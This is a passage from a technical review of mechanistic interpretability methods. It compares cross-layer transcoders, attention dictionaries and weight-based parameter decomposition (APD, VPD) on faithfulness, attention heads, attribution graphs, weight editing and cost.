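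When several MLP layers amplify a feature in turn, a CLT can represent this with one latent, while per-layer transcoders need one at each layer. Ameisen and colleagues report that this greatly simplifies the circuits. They also replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with the CLT's predictions, a demanding test because errors build up from layer to layer. Their largest CLT for that model, with 10 million latents, gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders. The prompts were limited to those where the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident, which excludes the easiest cases.

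### Skipping steps

A CLT latent that writes directly to later layers can leave out steps that the network performs. Suppose an early MLP layer reads "Paris" and writes "France", and a later MLP layer reads "France" and writes "French". In the training text, these two steps nearly always occur together. A faithful dictionary has an early latent from "Paris" to "France" and a later one from "France" to "French", and both are active on "Paris". A CLT can instead use a single early latent that reads "Paris", writes "France" to the early layer's output and writes "French" to the later layer's output. This reproduces both layers' outputs with one active latent instead of two, so the sparsity penalty is lower.

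The CLT's description is still wrong in two ways. First, if a researcher deletes "France" from the residual stream between the two layers, the original model no longer writes "French", but the CLT does. Second, if the model knows 100 French towns, the CLT may have 100 latents that each write both "France" and "French", and no latent for the general step from "France" to "French". When a text brings up France in some other way, the original model would still write "French", but the CLT might not.

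When Lindsey and colleagues proposed the idea, they described how one could "hop back" from a late latent to the early one that feeds it, without a chain of copies in between, and warned that the resulting causal account "likely differs from that of the underlying model". Ameisen and colleagues give the same warning about the model they build from CLT latents. For a given prompt, they add the CLT's errors back in and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the output exactly matches the original model's. They compare this to approximating a curve by its tangent, which agrees with the curve at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

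They check the CLT's account by disturbing the original model along a latent's direction and seeing whether the other latents and the output change as predicted. In the example above, this would expose the skipped step, because disturbing "France" changes "French" in the original model but not in the CLT's account. They report that the results were generally consistent with the account, though only qualitatively and with some deviations. This makes it unlikely that most of the connections they traced are wrong, but the check could still have missed some skipped steps.

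The incentive to skip is also limited. If the later layer writes "French" only when the text is about language, "Paris" alone doesn't predict it, and the CLT needs another latent at or after the point where both pieces of information are available. Skipping saves the most when an early feature fully determines a later one, and some of those cases are the copies and amplifications that the CLT is meant to remove.

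### One component for the whole network

An APD component covers all the weights the method decomposes, so one component can represent a mechanism that uses two layers. Braun and colleagues tested this by modifying their earlier toy network, which computes *x* + ReLU(*x*) for 100 inputs. They replaced its single MLP layer of 50 neurons with two layers of 25 neurons each. The network learned to compute each function partly in one layer and partly in the other.

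APD started with 200 components, because Braun and colleagues expected about half to stop responding to any input. For each function, they again measured how much each neuron contributes in the original network and in the best-matching component. The components closely followed the original and used the right neurons in both layers. However, there were more faults than in the one-layer version, with more components carrying two functions instead of one and some functions needing several components at once. Braun and colleagues traced some of these faults to the BatchTopK rule.

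This is the clearest demonstration of a multi-layer part found directly in the weights. The doubts about what the one-layer network computes apply here too, but the components still mostly captured a computation that the trained network had divided between layers.

APD somewhat favours components that occupy fewer matrices, because its simplicity loss penalises the summed ranks of a component's matrices. A computation that uses a rank-one piece of one matrix counts as 1, while an equivalent computation split between two matrices counts as 2. Braun and colleagues therefore expect APD to have more trouble with components that span many layers, and they would like a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how a network's computations are divided.

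A penalty of this kind does less harm in APD than in a CLT. A CLT latent can write to a later layer's output even though the early layer has no weights that do so. APD's components have to sum to the real weights, so the penalty can influence how the weights are divided among components, but it can't move the step from "France" to "French" out of the later layer.

### Grouping the pieces

VPD works with subcomponents to save memory. In the four-layer model, 10,000 full-size components would need about 280 billion numbers, while the subcomponents need about 121 million in total. But each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so VPD needs a further step to decide which ones to add together into full components. The 2025 SPD paper left this step implicit, and Bushnaq and colleagues supplied a method for it in 2026.

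Their rule is to choose the grouping that gives the shortest description of which parts the model uses. For a grouping of all the subcomponents into *k* groups,

cost = sum over groups of sᵢ × (log₂ k + α × rᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the number of tokens on which the model needs group *i*, meaning that at least one member of the group has an importance above 0.01. The rank rᵢ is the number of rank-one subcomponents in the group. Picking out one of *k* groups takes log₂ k bits, or 3 bits for eight groups. The second term stands for the length of the matrices, which a person has to read to understand a single text. The constant α sets the weight of this term.

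At α = 0, the best grouping puts the whole model into one component, since log₂ 1 is 0 and the cost disappears. A very large α prevents nearly all merging, except between subcomponents that the model always needs together.

Consider two subcomponents that the model needs equally often, on *s* tokens each, and let *co* be the share of one's tokens on which the model also needs the other. Kept apart, they cost 2*s* × (log₂ k + α). Merged, they form a group of rank 2 that the model needs on (2 − *co*) × *s* tokens, which costs (2 − *co*) × *s* × (log₂ k + 2α). This treats *k* as unchanged, since merging one pair out of thousands hardly affects it. The merged version is cheaper if

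α < [co / (1 − co)] × (log₂ k) / 2

With *k* = 10,000, log₂ *k* is about 13.3. If two components occur together half the time, merging them shortens the description when α is below about 6.6. This threshold rises to about 60 if they occur together 90 percent of the time and falls to about 0.7 at 10 percent. With *s* = 1,000, *co* = 0.5 and α = 1, the description length is about 28,600 bits for the separate pair and 22,900 for the merged pair. At α = 10, the lengths are about 46,600 and 49,900, so the components should stay separate.

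The condition holds only if a merged group is counted on every token where the model needs *either* member, which is how Bushnaq and colleagues define it. But their general formula for evaluating a merge uses a symbol they had defined as the number of tokens where the model needs *both*. Taken literally, the formula would make every merge worthwhile. This is probably a notation error, but anyone implementing the method from the formula should watch for it.

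There are too many possible groupings to try them all, so the algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges one pair of groups at a time. It ranks all pairs by how much merging them would change the objective, then picks one at random with a strong preference for the best. With the paper's setting, the best pair has about an 18 percent chance of being picked, and the best five together have about 63 percent. The randomness helps the search avoid poor groupings that it could get stuck with if it always merged the best pair. The algorithm merges until one group is left, then returns the grouping from the point where further merges stopped lowering the objective.

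In the three-neuron layer from earlier, the rule would put A-in and A-out together whatever the value of α, because the model always needs both or neither. For Paris, the result depends on α. Suppose the model needs the "Paris" piece on 100 tokens and the step from "France" to "French" on 1,000, including those 100. The same calculation for unequal frequencies gives a threshold for α of about 1.5. Above it, the step stays separate, so the general rule is still visible as its own part. If α is lower, the "Paris" piece joins the general step, and the pieces for other towns may follow.

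### What the grouping misses

The rule groups subcomponents only by whether the model needs them on the same token, but attention connects different tokens. In the induction task that Christensen and Smith used, the second layer's query comes from the final S and its key from the token that followed the first S. The query and key subcomponents work as a pair, but the model needs them at different positions, so nothing in the rule favors grouping them. Bushnaq and colleagues give the queries and keys of induction heads as an example of this limitation. It is serious because many of the computations that most clearly span several layers also span several tokens.

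Each subcomponent can also belong to only one group. A subcomponent shared by two mechanisms must therefore be grouped with one of them, form its own group, or cause both mechanisms to be merged into one group. Two subcomponents can be needed on the same tokens without being part of the same mechanism. For example, two unrelated subcomponents that both respond to "Paris" meet the grouping condition as well as two halves of one computation do.

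VPD groups subcomponents only after training, so it also tests them more strictly than it would test the finished components. In the earlier example, where one subcomponent adds 10 and another subtracts 10, VPD has to mark both as needed. If the two formed a single component, one mask would scale both, and their effects would cancel at every mask value. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes much trouble in practice.

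They didn't tune α carefully either. They say this was a low priority because single subcomponents were usually readable on their own and they rarely used the grouping in their analyses. That is a fair reason for reading subcomponents one at a time, but it leaves the components almost untested. Changing α can give anything from no merging to a single component for the whole model, so the reported groups depend heavily on a setting that few experiments support.

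### Multi-layer components in a real language model

For example, the four-layer model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Bushnaq and colleagues traced this prediction and found a component with one subcomponent in the value matrix of the second attention layer and two in the value matrix of the third. All three seem to matter mainly on opening angle brackets, such as "<" and "</", so the component is easy to label.

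The prediction depends on both layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the attention output subcomponents at "v" from each layer separately, the probability fell to 0.015 for the second layer and 0.02 for the third. But these tests removed the attention output that the model was using at that token, and none removed the bracket component as a unit. The three subcomponents may be one mechanism split across two layers, or separate pieces that happen to respond to the same token. The grouping rule would join them in either case.

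Other work with weight decomposition on language models doesn't settle whether a single group spanning several layers acts as one part. Mayner's experiment on the same model tested whether a set of groups was enough for a prompt, which is a different question. Christensen and Smith edited GPT-2 small in its first MLP layer, and Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix at a time, so neither could find a part that spans layers.

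No published experiment seems to have shown that a multi-layer parameter component in a real language model is a single mechanism. Cross-layer transcoders have been scaled much further than parameter decomposition, with up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku. But their latents span layers because the architecture lets them, so a latent that writes to ten layers isn't evidence that the model has one mechanism covering all ten.

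Bushnaq and colleagues suggest building the grouping into training, which would allow a direct test. One could train two decompositions of the same model, one with a separate mask for each subcomponent and one with a shared mask for each group. If the grouped version predicted text equally well while needing fewer parts, and withstood the same adversarial search, the groups would be doing something that their members can't do separately. Random groups of the same sizes would provide a baseline, since sharing masks makes the test easier for any grouping.

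## Can either method take attention layers apart?

In Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison, the transcoders replaced only the MLP layers of the four-layer model, while VPD also decomposed its 16 attention matrices. Attention is harder for dictionary methods because it moves information between tokens, while a transcoder computes each token's output from that token's input alone. Researchers have built several dictionaries for attention, but most are better at explaining what information moves than why it moves from one token and not another.

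### Queries, keys and values

At each token, an attention head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To work out how much the current token attends to an earlier one, the head computes an *attention score*, which is the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key. A softmax turns the scores for all the available tokens into positive weights that add up to 1. If the second "Aunt" in a text has a score of 2 with "Sally" and 0 with the only other token, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "Aunt".

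The heads in a layer add their outputs together, so several heads can produce a behaviour jointly. Suppose one head copies both names and commas, and a second attends only to commas and subtracts the copied comma. Together they copy only names, which neither does alone. A single head can also do several jobs, as with some heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and also help with acronyms. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat both patterns as signs of *attention superposition*, in which a layer spreads its operations over several heads and each head takes part in several operations. They cite a small, purpose-built network that fits five operations into two heads.

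### What a transcoder leaves out

Suppose two texts produce identical activations at the final "Aunt", but one mentions Aunt Sally earlier and the other Aunt Mary. The attention layer can give different outputs for the two texts, but a transcoder that reads only the activation at "Aunt" must give the same output for both.

This is why Ameisen and colleagues held the attention weights fixed on each prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 paper on transcoder circuits, still does so. With the weights fixed, a head is a linear map from one token to another, so researchers can calculate how much a latent at "Sally" affects a latent at "Aunt", but they can't explain why the head attended to "Sally" this way.

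Why the model attends to one token rather than another is often the main thing to explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The earlier kind of graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" because it attended to the "B" in the list of options, but not how it picked that option over the other two. Kamath and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and include several of the people who developed the earlier graphs, write that this missing information makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

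### Dictionaries for what attention moves

The simplest alternative is to train an SAE on the output of an attention layer. *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic note by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports that the resulting latents are broadly interpretable. Adding them to a graph of cross-layer transcoder latents shows the layer and token at which attention acted. This helped less than the researchers expected, because the new latents often resembled ones already in the graph. The new latents also can't explain how the attention weights are computed, since the SAE receives only the layer's output.

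Jermyn and colleagues preferred a *multitoken transcoder*. Each latent has an encoder that reads the source token, a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns that carries the latent's strength to later tokens, and a decoder that writes to those tokens. Because the mixture can include several heads, one latent can represent a behaviour that several heads share. When the researchers allowed each latent only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error, which is decent evidence that real models share behaviours between heads. The method still uses the original model's attention patterns, so it doesn't explain where those patterns come from.

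He and colleagues went further and replaced the whole layer, including its queries and keys. Their *low-rank sparse attention* (Lorsa) has thousands of heads, each of which reads one direction at the source token and writes one direction at the destination. A head's strength at a token is the sum of its readings at that token and earlier ones, each multiplied by its attention weight. If it reads 5 at one token and 1 at another, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its strength is 4.6. Only the strongest heads stay active. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replaced the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replaced the 32 heads in each layer, with 128 active per token.

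About a quarter of the learned heads corresponded to behaviours spread over several original heads. One of them, which predicts "you" when the word has appeared in a similar place earlier in the text, drew almost equally on two heads in the same layer of Pythia. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama together picked out the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 meets all three conditions.

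In 24 comparisons of how well a language model could explain Lorsa heads and SAE latents from Pythia, the Lorsa heads did better in six and worse in three, with no clear difference in the other 15. The version of the work that He et al. presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, also describes heads that match parts of words.

Lorsa calculates its own attention patterns, but it doesn't break that calculation into simple pieces. He et al. found that giving each head a smaller query and key space made reconstruction much worse, so each group of 64 Lorsa heads in Pythia shares one full-size pair of query and key matrices. They say this raises doubts about whether one can understand the heads independently. Most of the heads were inactive, and the errors resembled those of SAEs trained on the same layers.

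### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath and colleagues found a way to explain attention scores without replacing the attention layer. They use SAEs to write the residual stream at the query token and at the key token as sums of latents. Because the score is a product of the two, it becomes a sum over pairs of latents:

score = sum over pairs (i, j) of aᵢ × aⱼ × (**d**ᵢ · W_QK **d**ⱼ) + terms for offsets and SAE errors

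aᵢ and **d**ᵢ are the strength and direction of a latent at the query token, aⱼ and **d**ⱼ are the same for the key token, and W_QK combines the head's original query and key matrices. Suppose two latents are active at the query token with strengths 2 and 1, and one is active at the key token with strength 3. If the query latents' connections to the key latent are 0.5 and −0.2, the pairs contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 1 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6, for a score of 2.4.

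To use these scores, a researcher also has to know which heads carried each connection in the graph. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal can pass through any one head or skip them all at each layer, so there are about 370,000 routes between two latents five layers apart. Kamath and colleagues reduce the number of routes by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one attention layer. But the connections then no longer pass through MLP layers linearly, as they do with transcoders, and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

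Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the "Aunt Sally" text, information about "Aunt" first moves to "Sally", because a latent for first names at the query token pairs with a latent for titles at the key token. Later, the heads that attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally" respond partly to a latent for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed this latent from the keys of those heads, which were roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, so later heads probably compensate for the altered ones.

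In a second, less expected case, Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend more when the colour and the object match, and others attend more when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Haiku doesn't seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question.

These interventions make the explanations much more convincing than a list of plausible pairs. But how much attention a token gets depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. A token with a score of 5 gets most of the attention if the others score 0 and almost none if another scores 10. Kamath and colleagues have to look for such competition by hand. They also left the effect of position for later, and SAE errors prevented them from tracing how the model had recognised "1945" as the correct answer.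 The method explains a head's score on one prompt, but it doesn't divide the head into smaller parts that a researcher could find again on other prompts.

One could instead change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, a December 2025 paper, trained GPT-2 further to favor sparse attention. Explaining 90 percent of a connection between latents then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key tokens on average. This result describes the retrained model, and the original may do the same task differently.

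### Splitting the query and key matrices

VPD can treat an attention matrix like any other weight matrix. In the four-layer model, each query matrix turns the 768 numbers of the residual stream into six queries of 128 numbers each, one per head, and the key matrix does the same for keys. A subcomponent of the query matrix therefore has one read vector **v** and a write vector **u** with a separate block for each head, so it can act in one head or in all six.

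Multiplying out the query and key subcomponents turns a head's attention score into a sum over pairs, as in Kamath and colleagues' method:

score = sum over pairs (c, c′) of (**v**_c · **x**) × (**u**_c · R **u**_c′) × (**v**_c′ · **y**)

**x** is the activation at the query token and **y** the activation at the key token. Subcomponent c belongs to the query matrix and c′ to the key matrix, and each **u** is the block for the head in question. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens, which is how this model represents position. The formula leaves out small terms from Δ. If the two subcomponents read 2 and 3, and the dot product of their write vectors is 0.5 in one head and 0.1 in another, the pair adds 3 to the first head's score and 0.6 to the second's.

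The rotation lets a pair favour certain distances. In a two-dimensional example, let R turn the key by 60 degrees for each token of distance. Suppose both write vectors have length 1, with the key's at 0 degrees and the query's at 60 degrees. Their dot product is 1 at a distance of one token, 0.5 at two and −0.5 at three. This pair would make a head attend to the previous token regardless of the text.

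Both formulas can give the same score, but they divide it differently. Kamath and colleagues split the activations and leave the head's matrices whole. VPD splits the matrices, so each pair has a fixed strength that researchers can calculate before looking at any text.

Dictionary methods had already struggled with rank-one pieces. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of query and key features, with each feature able to interact only with its partner. They couldn't match the patterns well with a reasonable number of active features, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. VPD lets every query subcomponent interact with every key subcomponent. Its task is also easier, because its training requires only the final predictions to match, not the attention patterns. When Christensen and Smith used SPD on a toy induction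 circuit, it preserved the prediction but changed the first layer's attention pattern.

### Attention to the previous token

Bushnaq and colleagues studied attention mainly in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0). VPD uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents there, or 720 possible pairs. Head 1 in this layer places about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads attend to it less strongly.

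The largest query subcomponent (316) and the largest key subcomponent (329) are the two previous-token subcomponents mentioned earlier, which are necessary on nearly every token. Both have their largest weights in head 1 but also substantial weights in other heads. In several heads, including head 1, their interaction is strongest at short distances and becomes weak or negative at longer ones.

When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that otherwise attended there strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference to the average. On individual prompts, subtracting only the contribution of 316 paired with key subcomponent 329 also eliminated attention to recent tokens. This second test is more specific, because 316 has other partners, including key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation,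 brackets and newlines and is needed on 16 percent of tokens. The pair 316 and 119 favours longer distances and helps several heads attend back to the last clause or line break.

The pair accounts for where the heads attend. Bushnaq and colleagues then examined what information the heads move. Each head can read from only a 128-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The subspaces that different heads read from overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less, and the subspaces they write to overlap about as much as random ones, or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as only weak evidence that the heads carry different information from the same recent tokens.

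One prompt gives an example of such information, though in layer 3. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A value subcomponent at "princess" that responds to female words feeds an output subcomponent at "lost", and removing the output subcomponent changes the model's top prediction to "his". The query and key subcomponents involved are active on almost every token, so the model seems to use its general previous-token attention to move the information that the subject is female.

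### "It is" and "there is"

In a rarer behaviour, query subcomponent 308 reads strongly from copula verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It is needed mostly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, and usually not after "he" or "they". Key subcomponent 218 reads "it", and the two together make the verb attend back to that word, mainly in head 3 and slightly in head 5. Key subcomponent 485 does a similar job, mostly for "there". The detector is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

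In attention, reading strength and causal importance can differ. For example, subcomponent 308 may read a large value at "is", but without a matching key earlier in the text, it barely changes the attention weights and the model can do without it.

### Limits of the evidence

Bushnaq and colleagues write that VPD gives a satisfying decomposition of attention shared between heads "perhaps for the first time". Their case is strongest for previous-token attention, where they removed a part and several heads changed as predicted. The evidence for the "it is" detector is mostly which tokens its parts respond to and how much the pair adds to the score. Removing a part that matters only on a few verbs would barely change an average over many prompts.

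Even the first result needs a better control. Subcomponent 316 is the largest query subcomponent in the layer and is nearly always active, so removing it should change attention more than removing one of the 14 others. Removing an equally large random piece of the query matrix would show how much of the effect is due to size.

The spread of a subcomponent's weight over several heads is weak evidence by itself that those heads share a mechanism, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose head 1 and head 2 have separate query circuits that happen to read the same direction **v** and write **u**₁ and **u**₂. Their sum is a rank-one matrix. If the model needs both circuits on the same tokens, VPD's penalties are lower for one merged subcomponent than for two, so VPD would report a single part that spans both heads. Its training does not reward keeping a part inside one head. Two circuits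 with the same input and the same timing could be called one mechanism for most purposes, but then the finding that mechanisms span heads is partly a consequence of that definition.

Parts that are active on 97 or nearly 100 percent of tokens also do little to make an explanation sparse. If subcomponent 316 reads a similar value each time, it works almost like a constant query, and the attention score depends mostly on the key and the distance. This is a plausible description of previous-token attention. But VPD has trouble separating mechanisms that are always active together, so subcomponent 316 may be a mixture of several.

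All three detailed cases come from layer 1, which the researchers chose, in a model with four layers and six heads per layer. It is also the simplest layer, with 848 of the model's roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use, counting its MLP matrices. The other layers have between 1,943 and 3,709. The method might be much harder to use in a layer with hundreds of query subcomponents, which would have tens of thousands of pairs.

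Kamath and colleagues also chose their own examples, but they studied a model in practical use and tested several explanations by intervening. Lorsa has been applied to a model with eight billion parameters. Nobody seems to have run either of these methods on the four-layer model, or VPD on the attention layers of a model as large as Haiku or Llama, so we can't yet tell how much of VPD's tidier account of attention is due to splitting the weights and how much to the model's small size.

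## Are the two approaches rivals or complements?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue for weight decomposition as an alternative to learned dictionaries, while Cao and colleagues want to use activations and weights together. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the strongest arguments against dictionaries apply to sparse autoencoders trained on a single layer and are much weaker against transcoders. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what people want to explain.

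### The case for replacing dictionaries

A transcoder can compute functions that the original layer can't. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore argue that to design a transcoder that computes the same way as the layer, researchers already need a fairly clear idea of how the layer computes, which is what they are trying to find out. Parameter components avoid this problem because any combination of them is a set of weights that the original architecture could have.

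VPD still relies on its own guesses that the useful pieces of a matrix have rank one and that only a few matter on each token. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

Researchers at Apollo Research, where APD was developed, made a broader case in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguishing features of the activations from features of the model. Suppose a model's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats them as unrelated. An SAE trained on its activations would describe the curve, which is a fact about the data that the model never uses.

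Intermediate steps cause a similar problem. In Olah's toy network, two neurons compute the absolute value of *x* as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so their activations are (3, 0) when *x* is 3 and (0, 3) when *x* is −3. An SAE trained on these neurons would find one latent for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, both easy to label. But the next matrix reads only the sum of their activations, so the sign doesn't affect the rest of the model. A weight decomposition gives one subcomponent that reads *x* and writes (1, −1) to the neurons, and another that reads (1, 1) from them.

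Lucius Bushnaq argues in a forum note, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations. For example, later layers might read *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* from the activation (*a*, *b*). All three are features of the model, but two latents are enough to reconstruct the activation, so a sparsity penalty discourages a third.

These arguments are weaker against transcoders, which use information about what a layer does with its input. The Apollo researchers list transcoders and crosscoders among the possible remedies, although they doubt that the standard version of any public technique handles all their examples. They also propose using weights "instead of or to supplement activations". In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, someone who seems to be one of its authors agrees that the post is not a knockdown argument.

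Lee Sharkey, who worked on all three weight-based methods, explained the difference in terms of variables and computations in a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. An SAE might find separate latents for cats in two positions, but in his view, whether the network has one cat variable or two depends on whether its computations treat those positions differently. He added that some activation-based methods also look for computations, and mentioned one from Anthropic that replaces single directions with multidimensional transformations.

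### The case for using both

Cao and colleagues start from the idea that activations hold information, and that weights read it, transform it and write the result. A latent does not show which weights produced it, and the weights alone can be decomposed in many ways, so their method, ASPD, ties each weight component to one activation feature.

A reader of the Apollo post made a more basic objection to relying on weights. Even someone who fully understands the weights of a classifier that separates A from B can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. Weight decomposition does depend on data in this sense, since Bushnaq and colleagues label subcomponents by looking at the passages that need them. But the objection shows only that researchers need to look at inputs, not that they need a dictionary.

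The best practical argument for dictionaries is that Anthropic's circuit-tracing team has used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and has confirmed several explanations by intervening on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a cross-layer transcoder may skip steps that the model takes. Olah's toy transcoder that memorises an input also comes from Anthropic, as does a proposed fix. These researchers treat unfaithfulness as a fault to measure and reduce, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues treat it as a reason to decompose the model's parameters instead.

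The two groups also work together. Bushnaq co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, among others. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues thank Olah for a long correspondence about how subcomponents interact.

### Tracing a prediction

Both approaches can produce an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which parts influenced which others on one prompt. In VPD's version, the influence of an earlier subcomponent on a later one is

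slope × (what the earlier one reads) × (its causal importance)

where the slope measures how much the later subcomponent's reading changes when the earlier one's changes slightly, with all the subcomponents in between held fixed. If the earlier one reads 4, has an importance of 1 and the slope is 0.3, its influence is 1.2.

Bushnaq and colleagues built such a graph for the four-layer model's prediction of "her" after "The princess lost". They searched for a small set of subcomponents that could still predict "her" under random and adversarial masks, and kept 150. The two strongest paths make sense. One is the attention path already described, which carries the information that the subject is female. The other detects the verb "lost" and favours object pronouns.

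The 150 subcomponents alone predict "her" with a probability of 1.000, compared with 0.586 for the original model. This is probably because the search rewarded only a high probability for "her", so it could drop subcomponents that support other words. Under adversarial masks the probability falls to 0.443, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a sign that the graph is still missing part of the computation.

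Without random or adversarial masks, the search found a graph of only six subcomponents, almost exactly those on the two strongest paths. This graph gives "her" a probability of 0.895 and looks like a complete explanation. A similar 14-part graph for the closing bracket in "< u , v >" also predicts the right token, but fails completely under adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the published work on small circuits has this problem, because researchers often choose a circuit's parts by masking the others without an adversary.

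Transcoder graphs and VPD graphs are inaccurate in different ways. Once Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed and add the errors back, latents affect one another linearly, so their influences can be calculated exactly, but only within a replacement model. VPD calculates influences through the model's own nonlinearities using slopes, which describe only small changes. Suppose an attention head gives one token a score of 10 and another a score of 0, so the first gets 99.995 percent of the attention. The slope there is about 0.000045, and multiplying it by the score gives an influence of 0.00045. Yet setting the score to 0 would cut the token's attention to 50 percent.

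Both kinds of graph record how much one part added to another on a particular prompt (1.2, for example), but not the rule for how much it would add on a different one. So neither graph can be run as a program, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues call their explanations incomplete. The sparse models behind the graphs can be run, but the cross-layer transcoder relies on the original model to compute attention, and VPD's importance network uses the original model's activations to determine which subcomponents to keep. Nobody seems to have built both kinds of graph for the same prompt on the same model, although the four-layer model now has transcoders as well as subcomponents.

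### Editing the weights

VPD should be better suited to editing, because its components are pieces of the model's real weights. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the four-layer model complete every emoticon as the surprised face ":o". This is hard because colons and semicolons mostly appear in ordinary text, where the edit should leave the model's predictions unchanged.

Six subcomponents in the output matrix of the third MLP layer are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon. An edit to one of them kept its read vector and replaced its write vector, a single vector of 768 numbers, with one that raises the probability of "o".

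For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues fine-tuned the same matrix with *LoRA*, which trains a small low-rank matrix and adds it to the existing weights. They rewarded predicting "o" after an emoticon's first character and penalised changes to the other predictions. They then measured side effects both on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon and on all text where the edited subcomponent isn't needed.

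| LoRA training set | Fewer side effects near emoticons | Fewer side effects on all other text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | LoRA | Manual edit |
| 947 examples | LoRA | LoRA |

Fine-tuning did clearly better once it had enough examples. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. They also say this was the first interpretable editing technique they tried, and that a write vector chosen to avoid disturbing the last layer might do better. They think VPD is promising for edits where labelled examples are hard to get or where people need to understand the change.

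The experiment gives some support for the point about labelled examples. The LoRA was trained on the tokens where VPD marked the chosen subcomponent as needed, so VPD had already supplied the labels. Someone could use VPD just to find examples and leave the edit to fine-tuning. But the experiment also measured success only on tokens where that subcomponent is active, so it doesn't show how many other emoticons the edit missed.

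The emoticon test included no dictionary, but Cao and colleagues did compare edits on single matrices from three larger models. They picked a latent from a separately trained SAE, removed the weight components that affected it most, and checked how much the other latents changed. They then divided the precision of each edit by the precision of removing the same number of random components. VPD scored between 0.4 and 0.9, so its edits were less precise than random ones. PD Transcoders, their version of transcoders written as weight components, scored between 2.0 and 4.3. The test may favour methods whose parts resemble SAE latents, since those were the targets, but a useful weight decomposition should still beat random removal.

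### Size and cost

Dictionaries are far ahead in scale. Researchers have trained them on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the largest model that VPD has decomposed as a whole has 67 million parameters, of which it covers 28 million. Part of the gap exists because dictionaries don't have to cover a whole model. The GPT-4 autoencoder covered one layer, and researchers can train SAEs or per-layer transcoders on only the layers that interest them.

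Covering every layer takes a lot of computing resources with dictionaries too. In a model with 32 layers and the same number of latents at each, a cross-layer transcoder needs almost nine times as many vectors as a set of per-layer transcoders, because each latent also has a write vector for every later layer.

VPD's compute requirements grow for other reasons. Each training step runs the original model once and masked versions four times, once with random masks and three times with adversarial ones. It also trains the importance network, whose input grows with the model. With the same design, the importance network for a model with 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 16,384 neurons per layer would receive about 1.2 million activations per token, compared with 27,648 for the four-layer model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger models will need a larger importance network,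 and that deeper ones may need more adversarial steps. Each new model also needs careful tuning of the importance penalty and two learning rates.

It is also unclear whether VPD's components are as good in larger models. When Cao and colleagues applied VPD to one matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, its components scored 0.20 and 0.22 on intruder detection, about the same as guessing. Ignoring low importance values, as Bushnaq and colleagues did, didn't help much. Cao and colleagues were comparing VPD with their own method, and a VPD specialist might have tuned it better, but no result on a model of that size contradicts theirs.

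VPD would take less compute if it decomposed a model only on the texts relevant to a question, such as passages of computer code. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. It would give up the complete account of the model that motivates the method, and would make VPD more like a dictionary trained on one domain.

### Using one method to help the other

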